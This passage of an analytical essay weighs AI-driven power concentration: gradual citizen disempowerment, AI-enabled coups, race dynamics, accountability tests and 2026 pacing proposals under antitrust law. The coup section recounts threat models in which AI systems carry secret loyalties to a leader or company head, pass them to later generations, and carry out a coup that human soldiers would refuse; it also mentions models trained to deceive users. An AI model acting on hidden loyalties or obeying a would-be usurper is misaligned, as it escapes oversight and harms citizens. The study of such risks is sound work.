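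States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, think this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and some may refuse orders. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the policing and paperwork, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens.

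*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists, offers a theory of how this kind of dependence affects rulers. In their selectorate theory, the selectorate is everyone with a formal part in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the supporters the leader needs to stay in power. A leader with a large coalition does best by providing things that benefit everyone, while one with a small coalition can buy support with private rewards.

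Suppose a leader has $10 billion to spend, and a health service at that price would be worth $3,000 to each citizen. If the leader depends on a coalition of 10 million people, each would get only $1,000 in cash, so they would prefer the health service. They would prefer cash if the coalition had fewer than about 3.3 million members, and in a coalition of 1,000 each would get $10 million. Members of a small coalition also have reason to stay loyal. If a challenger would pick 1,000 new supporters at random from a selectorate of a million, a member who deserts the leader has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked.

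Voters can keep their influence after they lose their jobs, because election rules decide how many supporters a leader needs in a democracy. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians court them because they vote. But their influence depends on officials reporting the true result and soldiers refusing to help a defeated president stay in office. If AI replaced those officials and soldiers, a president might be able to ignore an election, and the number of supporters needed to hold power could then shrink without any change in the law.

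The closest real examples are rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can be more independent of the public and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast part of the dependence that helped to create them. However, the Norwegian state still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to run its ministries and armed forces, so we can't infer from its experience what would happen if a state needed its people for none of these things.

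Kulveit and colleagues also expect citizens to lose influence even in a country that keeps holding free elections. Politicians might rely on AI to recommend and draft laws and to explain existing ones. Paying everyone an income out of AI profits would relieve poverty, but people would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed them. Power would not necessarily pass to a small group of humans, since executives and ministers might lose control too.

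Competition makes it harder to resist these changes. It pushes developers to let their AI decide, and it could also push armies to replace human soldiers with machines. In the past, rivalry between states often gave ordinary people more bargaining power, because governments needed them to fight and pay for wars. With capable enough AI, rivalry would instead reward governments that could manage without them. A paper by MacInnes and others, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, says that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". If some countries limited AI and others didn't, the strongest economies might end up being those whose citizens had the least influence. Having more rivals therefore wouldn't solve this problem and might make it worse.

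The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also act on what they expect. Depositors who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to make them dispensable could strike or vote for limits on AI years before it does.

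This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is automatic, but opposition would have to come early. A strike by half of all workers might stop about half of the economy's output today, but only about 5 per cent if AI did 90 per cent of the work. By then, according to Kulveit and colleagues, governments might also use AI to predict unrest and stop it before it spread. People would have the most power to resist before the predicted harm occurred, when it is hardest to persuade others to join in. Jedlička expects major social conflict but does not claim that the people resisting would win. Such conflict could also give a government an excuse to take more power.

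### Seizing a state with few accomplices

A small group might seize power before citizens slowly lose influence. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, take control of an established democracy. A coup can already require few soldiers, and they cite one in Gabon with 150 and one in Ghana in 1981 with ten. But the rest of the army has to stand aside, and soldiers in mature democracies rarely take part in coups or expect others to do so.

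People who refuse orders limit leaders in less dramatic ways too. In 1973, President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than carry it out. A third official obeyed, but the public outcry helped bring Nixon down. An AI system that simply followed instructions would have dismissed the prosecutor at once, without any resignations.

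AI systems could be openly loyal to a leader. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first if the two conflict. The head of state could then order a coup that human soldiers would have refused to carry out. The head of an AI company could secretly do something similar by telling the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation loyal to him. Each generation would pass this loyalty on to the next, including the systems the company eventually sold to the army.

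A leader might also keep the best AI for himself. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a system that matched human experts, if that system needed as much computing as a human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. Someone with sole access to even a million copies could use them to break into military networks, design weapons or search the constitution for loopholes.

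Davidson and colleagues consider the danger much greater if one AI project is far ahead of the rest, because nobody outside it would have the skill to check its systems for hidden loyalties. They recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers. How much this helps depends on what the loyal systems do when others rebel. Suppose each of four suppliers has an independent 5 per cent chance of selling systems with a secret loyalty. The chance that all four do so is less than one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does is about 19 per cent. Buying from four suppliers is therefore much safer than buying from one if the loyal systems would stop the disloyal ones, but more dangerous if a quarter of the army is enough for a coup.

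Even perfect competition between suppliers of military robots would not prevent a coup if all the robots obeyed the same president. Davidson and colleagues propose structuring the chain of command so that no single person directs enough military AI to stage one.

Davidson and colleagues' scenarios require AI that surpasses top human experts, and some also require robots that can replace soldiers. They do not estimate how many leaders would attempt a coup. In April 2025, they wrote that developers could already train models to deceive users about the models' intentions, but that this deception was basic and easy to discover. They think safeguards could make the risk of a coup very low if governments and developers prepared them in time.

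### The trap in a race to superintelligence

Fear of a foreign rival gives leaders a reason to skip those safeguards. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI that matches people at most tasks. The original project employed more than 100,000 people, yet most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. An AI project could be easier to keep secret because it might need far fewer people.

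In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligent AI would defeat its own purpose. They take the assumptions of those who want America to race and work out what else would follow, without trying to prove that such AI is possible or dangerous.

Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. According to Katzke and Futerman, it could do so only if it improved military power too suddenly for rivals to keep up and also disabled their nuclear deterrents. Advocates also assume that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Otherwise, China would have no reason to race and America no reason to fear that it might.

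On these assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. As in the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM, it might attack data centres, hoping that a limited strike would not start a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways America might avoid such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. America might hide the project, but China could notice the electricity use, the construction and the movements of researchers. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem either, because America gains no lasting lead if China can steal the results, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

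If America finished the project without a war, it might still lose control of what it had built. An AI that could defeat the world's armies would be especially dangerous to lose control of. A sudden jump in capability would leave little time to develop new ways of controlling the AI, and a government in a race would move staff and computers from safety work to making the AI more capable.

If the AI obeys its makers, the few people in charge of it would be stronger than every foreign army, and therefore stronger than their own country's army, police and courts. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, asks how Congress could oversee an agency with that much power or how judges could enforce a ruling against it. America would lose the liberal democracy it was racing to protect. A race makes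 this worse because the project would have to be fast and secret, so the public might learn about the new power only after somebody had it.

The argument is strong against somebody who is certain that superintelligence would be decisive, but most governments are not certain. They could therefore race to build it without being willing to start a war over it. A government that sees a 10 per cent chance of a decisive advantage might well spend $100 billion to get there first, but it would be much less willing to bomb a nuclear power over the same chance.

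Military power abroad also does not necessarily bring power at home. America's nuclear monopoly did not let the bomb's makers rule the country, and in 1946 Congress put the programme under a civilian commission. But a superintelligent AI would be far more useful than an atomic bomb to somebody who wanted to rule his own country, because it could watch people, run ministries and direct robots. Katzke and Futerman's case is therefore stronger than the nuclear comparison suggests, provided that the AI can do all this without many human helpers.

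They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, both countries get 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets nothing. (Their own table, read in the usual order, has the last two payoffs the wrong way round.) If p is the probability that the rival holds back, a country does better by holding back when

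10p > 2p + (1 − p),

which means when p is above one in nine. Neither side would need much trust. The result depends heavily on how attractive it is to race alone.

| Points for racing alone | How likely the rival's restraint must be |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 11% |
| 6 | More than 20% |
| 9 | More than 50% |
| 12 | No probability is high enough |

Katzke and Futerman can justify putting a low value on winning, because a country that raced alone could still lose control of its AI or its democracy. But they treat each country as a single actor that wants to survive. The people who decide whether to race may be the same people who would control the finished AI. They could gain from the end of democratic checks, so that danger may do little to deter them, however much it concerns ordinary citizens. A president or company head who saw it that way might value winning at 12 even if it was worth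 only 2 to the country.

### How far rivals protect people

Pluralists can answer that all these dangers are worse under a single authority. Where several AI companies compete, a customer who distrusts one can use another, and an engineer who refuses to build a secret loyalty into a model can join a competitor and warn it. The competitor has the skill to investigate and a commercial reason to publish its findings. Where several states compete, people can emigrate, and foreign governments and newspapers can expose abuses that a local censor would hide. Within a state, courts, regional governments and rival agencies can refuse to cooperate with a leader who breaks the law. AI Frontiers quotes James Madison's principle that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and a single AI project would have no equal rival to check it.

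Davidson and colleagues agree with much of this. They want several independent groups to have access to the most capable AI, and they advise governments not to centralise its development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. They add that even powerful leaders have good reason to support such protections, since none can be sure of being the one who seizes power. Similarly, in 1215 English barons forced King John to accept limits on his authority, mainly to protect themselves, and later generations extended some of those limits to everyone else.

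The barons had castles and armed men, though, and the king needed their taxes. Being able to leave likewise protects people only if somebody wants them. A company that loses a tenth of its researchers today loses about a tenth of its research labour. If AI did 95 per cent of the research, the company would lose only 0.5 per cent in the same walkout. An unhappy customer matters to a company only while they have money to spend, and an emigrant needs another country willing to admit them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make people less valuable as workers everywhere, so competition between employers or countries might protect people less just when they need it more.

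Some checks on power do not depend on people's value as workers. A legislature with its own AI experts and systems could examine the army's robots for hidden loyalties, even if the robots had replaced every soldier. A court could do the same for the police. But neither would be very independent if it had to rent its AI from the company or ministry it was supposed to check.

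## Does concentration by default justify central coordination?

Even if an AI race would concentrate power, advocates of central coordination still have to show that joint limits would do better. The limits would have to bind the leading developers, and whoever set them would have to be more accountable than the winner of the race. They would also have to be at least as safe as any other way to keep power dispersed.

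These conditions affect one another. Let r be the probability that the race ends in unaccountable power, c the probability that the coordinating body itself becomes unaccountable, and f the probability that its limits fail to bind the leaders, so that the race goes on as before. If limits that do bind remove the danger of the race altogether, coordination is safer when

c + (1 − c) × f × r < r.

With r at 40 per cent and f at 50 per cent, this holds if c is below 25 per cent. If competition law and open-weight models could reduce r to 25 per cent, c would have to be below about 14 per cent. If the limits never bound the leaders, even a tiny risk of abuse would be too high. Nobody knows these probabilities, and evidence that the race is dangerous helps estimate only r. The comparison also leaves out other effects of a slowdown, such as fewer accidents or later cures for diseases.

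### Four tests of accountability

People can hold a powerful body to account if they can inspect it, challenge its decisions, remove its leaders and keep it to a limited task. Inspection means outsiders can check what the body does without relying on its own reports. Challenge means anyone harmed by a decision can take it to an independent judge who has the power to reverse it. Removing leaders and limiting the task matter most when the body does its job badly or starts doing other jobs, for instance if officials who cap training runs begin deciding which political uses of AI to allow.

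A body that passes only one of the tests may be barely accountable. Voters can't punish officials for decisions that stay secret, and a damning inspection changes little if no court or parliament can act on it.

| Option | Inspection | Challenge | Removal | Limits on scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated race | What companies choose to disclose | Ordinary lawsuits; customers can leave | Shareholders, unless founders control the votes | None specific to AI |
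| Competition kept open by law | Anyone can study open-weight models; courts can demand documents | Courts, and rivals to switch to | Voters can replace the enforcers, but not company directors | Enforcers may act only against anticompetitive conduct |
| Single national project | Officials and legislators with security clearance | Courts, if they can see secret evidence | Voters can replace the government | Whatever the law sets, as long as the project obeys it |
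| Agreed limits on pace | Auditors from outside the company or country | Depends on the statute or treaty | Citizens can replace only their own government | Officials can stop a training run without owning a model |

The last entry is an important advantage of agreed limits. A regulator could stop a training run without gaining control of the model, just as a bank supervisor can close a bank without getting its deposits. A national project would put the power to forbid AI development and the most capable AI in the same hands. Officials could still abuse the power to stop training runs by holding back one company's model and approving another's. A company whose model was held back would need a court that could decide within weeks.

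### Keeping competition open

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose central limits on who may build or hold powerful models. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce once knowledge of how to build the models has spread, and that they leave society dependent on a few developers whose mistakes would affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences where attacks would land. For example, a company can filter fraudulent emails out of its incoming mail, whether or not the model that wrote them should have refused.

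Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on AI taking decades to transform the economy, which would give society time to repair its defences as problems appear. They expect this pace because organisations adopt new technology slowly. But an AI company can adopt its own models much faster than a hospital can adopt them. If research inside such a company speeds up sharply, its lead could grow before the rest of the economy has changed much.

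Competition law has a similar weakness. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and got a ruling on remedies in September 2025. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would double almost 15 times during a case that long. American law also allows a company to win a monopoly by building a better product. Enforcers can stop the leading AI company from buying its rivals or tying up the chip supply, but they can do little about a lead that comes from its own research. Open-weight models limit the leader's power over its customers, but whoever has the most hardware can still do the most with those models.

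Governments could also set safety rules for several competing developers without merging them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers it fairly feasible to regulate the bad effects of a race among Western companies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most tasks as well as people.) Competition can also encourage safety, because companies have reason to look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

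Open competition under ordinary law is therefore an option besides an unrestrained race and a central authority. If AI progress is gradual, it passes the tests about as well as any alternative. It is much less reassuring if one developer's lead could become decisive within months.

### A single national project

A government could end the race at home by merging its AI developers into one project. Forethought thinks this would probably reduce racing between Western companies but may not reduce racing with China. The United States could build a longer lead by pooling its companies' compute, which would give it enough time to slow down at the most dangerous stage.

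The earlier formula for followers gives a rough idea of how much a merger would lengthen the lead. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, merging three equal developers triples the compute for one training run, which is equal to about five months of growth. That would lengthen an American lead of seven months to about a year. But if China also merged three equal developers, the lead would fall back to seven months. Forethought also points out that bureaucracy might slow the project, and that China might try to delay it, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

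The effect of centralization on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could draw on government expertise, but it would be a more valuable target, so rivals would try harder to break in.

It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no rival to expose its misconduct and less reason to sell its best AI to the public. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president would not have to divide his attention among several projects.

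Congress could try to build safeguards into the project. It could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and forbid the project to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media. It could even confine the project to pre-training and leave everything else to private companies. Forethought doubts that such safeguards would last. Competition can force a company to sell its best model to survive, but a monopoly that sells its best model only because of a rule can stop if the rule changes. There may also be nothing to prevent a project with enormous power from ignoring the checks on it. Forethought concludes that centralization is "probably net bad", but stresses that it is very unsure and that nobody should be confident of the opposite.

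An international project would be harder for a single president to capture. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) weighs the pros and cons of such a project and describes its best version. Several governments could inspect it from inside, but fewer projects would remain to compete with it. The public might not trust it, since majorities in Buterin's polls preferred a ten-year delay even to a multinational monopoly.

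### A ten-year delay under mutual inspection

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026, recommends a delay of the same length. Kokotajlo's group presents its proposal, Plan A, as advice, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan would forbid rapid acceleration from using AI to do AI research, so that progress stays closer to its historical pace, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

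Each side would have to know that the other was complying. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two governments would trace chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The planners estimate that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way. The governments would then move the chips to licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors could visit and would install monitoring equipment. Engineers would need one or two years to get that equipment ready.

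The missing 1.5 per cent could matter, because out of every 10 million chips it would be 150,000, more than the 100,000 that xAI's Colossus data centre had when it opened in 2024. A secret project would have to gather them from many owners, then power them with roughly 200 megawatts without anyone noticing. Small hidden sites are more likely, and they could run existing models more easily than train new ones.

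Plan A also calls for total research transparency. Developers that published their methods could no longer build a lead from secrets, which would weaken the compounding predicted in the concentration reply. Outside scientists would also have a chance to spot dangers. But anyone with hidden chips would get the latest methods too.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI. This gives the two governments strong powers to inspect each other, but it does less for everyone else. American voters can replace one of the two regulators, Chinese citizens can replace neither, and a company in India might have to give up its chips under rules its government had no part in writing. Two rivals that control nearly all the world's AI chips could also find they share interests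 against their own citizens. The two governments would be more accountable under the plan if other countries had a say and courts could hear complaints, though each addition would make agreement harder to reach.

### Proposals and promises in 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), eventually had 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They wanted the world to have the option to slow down, since competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown or say who should decide on one.

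Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and set out three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each AI company with almost the same access as its employees.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

He committed Anthropic to the first step only. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

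Evaluators improve inspection, but they don't give the public a way to challenge a company or remove its leaders. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

The third step needed the American and Chinese governments, and neither was willing. Alberto reports in the newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump's answer was "whoever wins AI wins". The newsletter also quotes China's *Global Times* calling the proposal an attempt to preserve American hegemony.

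On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These measures monitor a company but don't limit how fast it develops AI. The White House was considering whether to turn the promises into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In early December it announced deadlines instead. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that is too strict.

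By then Amodei had asked for more than voluntary promises. On 30 November, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, he suggested that Congress consider independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports, though its smaller research projects continued. The delay showed that a leading developer can slow down a little by itself, but six weeks is much less than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

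Amodei's pause would preserve a lead. If capability doubled with each new model and every developer waited 60 to 90 days between models, a leader with twice its rival's capability would still have twice as much a year later. OpenAI's limit would let the rival catch up, because the leader would have to wait at the limit until it could prove its safeguards. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power should therefore prefer a limit, or a checkpoint that works like one, unless the main danger is that research by AI will make the lead grow faster.

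A country that limits AI development alone can also delay it only so long before rivals catch up. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and keep their pace, they will catch up once American delays total seven months. An American slowdown of a year or two would need Chinese participation or much stricter chip controls. American officials would not welcome a shorter lead, though a pluralist might.

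By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no law to limit the pace of AI. The Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new ones. It also reports that Nvidia is requiring some foreign cloud companies to confirm where its chips are, which could help with verification.

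### When a slowdown resembles a cartel

In an ordinary cartel, competitors agree to produce less so that each can earn more. Leading AI developers would be doing something similar if they agreed to release models more slowly. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing rules would benefit Anthropic and other established companies because newcomers could not afford to comply.

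The capacity model used earlier shows how an agreement to limit spending could let new firms enter, and how the cost of proving compliance could keep them out. In a market worth $10 billion a year, two equal developers each keep $2.5 billion after running costs. If competition makes each spend $2 billion on research and training, each earns $0.5 billion. An agreement to halve that spending would triple their profit to $1.5 billion. But a third firm could then enter, since each of the three would keep about $1.1 billion after running costs and need to spend only $1 billion on research and training. If audits and licences cost every developer another $0.5 billion, the third firm would stay out, and the first two would still earn $1 billion each.

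Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, sees that danger. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In Ya Libnan, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, makes a similar complaint about fixed costs. As an example of such a cost, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.25 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. The same amount would be half the revenue of a company with sales of $400 million, although a smaller company would presumably need less evaluation.

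American law treats such agreements severely. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most of them by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds per se, without hearing any justification, and these include agreements between competitors to restrict output. Felstead (2026) thinks a court might put a joint pause in that category (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

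Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous work, but in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

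The design of a pause affects the legal risk. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a safety test, and others then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute, but the companies have little reason to trust one another. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend than a pact among the companies. Notification, verification and penalties make a pause more effective, but they also prove to a court that an agreement exists.

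Companies have safer ways to cooperate. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a pact to slow development with joint investment in safety research, where each company still sets its own timetable. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan in advance, which ProMarket recommends for joint work on cyber defence. The Mercatus Center, commenting on a review of the government's guidelines, argues that cooperation should be judged by whether it hurts consumers, and that cooperation in AI can increase competition. That reasoning supports sharing warnings about a dangerous flaw much more than it supports a pause, because restricting output is one of the harms the Mercatus Center lists.

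Disagreement about whether AI companies need an exemption comes partly from confusing safety cooperation with a joint slowdown. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Those talks appeared to be more about safety cooperation than a joint slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. But Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse. A narrower bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies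 share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, but would not obviously let them agree on a pace of development.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring all frontier developers to stop at defined thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. This is a good answer to the charge of collusion. Such a law would also do better on the tests of accountability than a private agreement, because legislators would debate the limits in public, companies could challenge them in court, and voters could replace the people who set them. Amodei's call for legislation in November moved towards this solution.

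Large companies could still lobby for rules that suit them, so the charge of regulatory capture would remain. Congress could reduce that risk by exempting small developers or paying for their audits. But as Ya Libnan notes, safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and alter to remove most safeguards. Rules that covered every such model would need an authority with power over thousands of developers and users. That would be much closer to the central control that pluralists fear than a limit on half a dozen companies would be.
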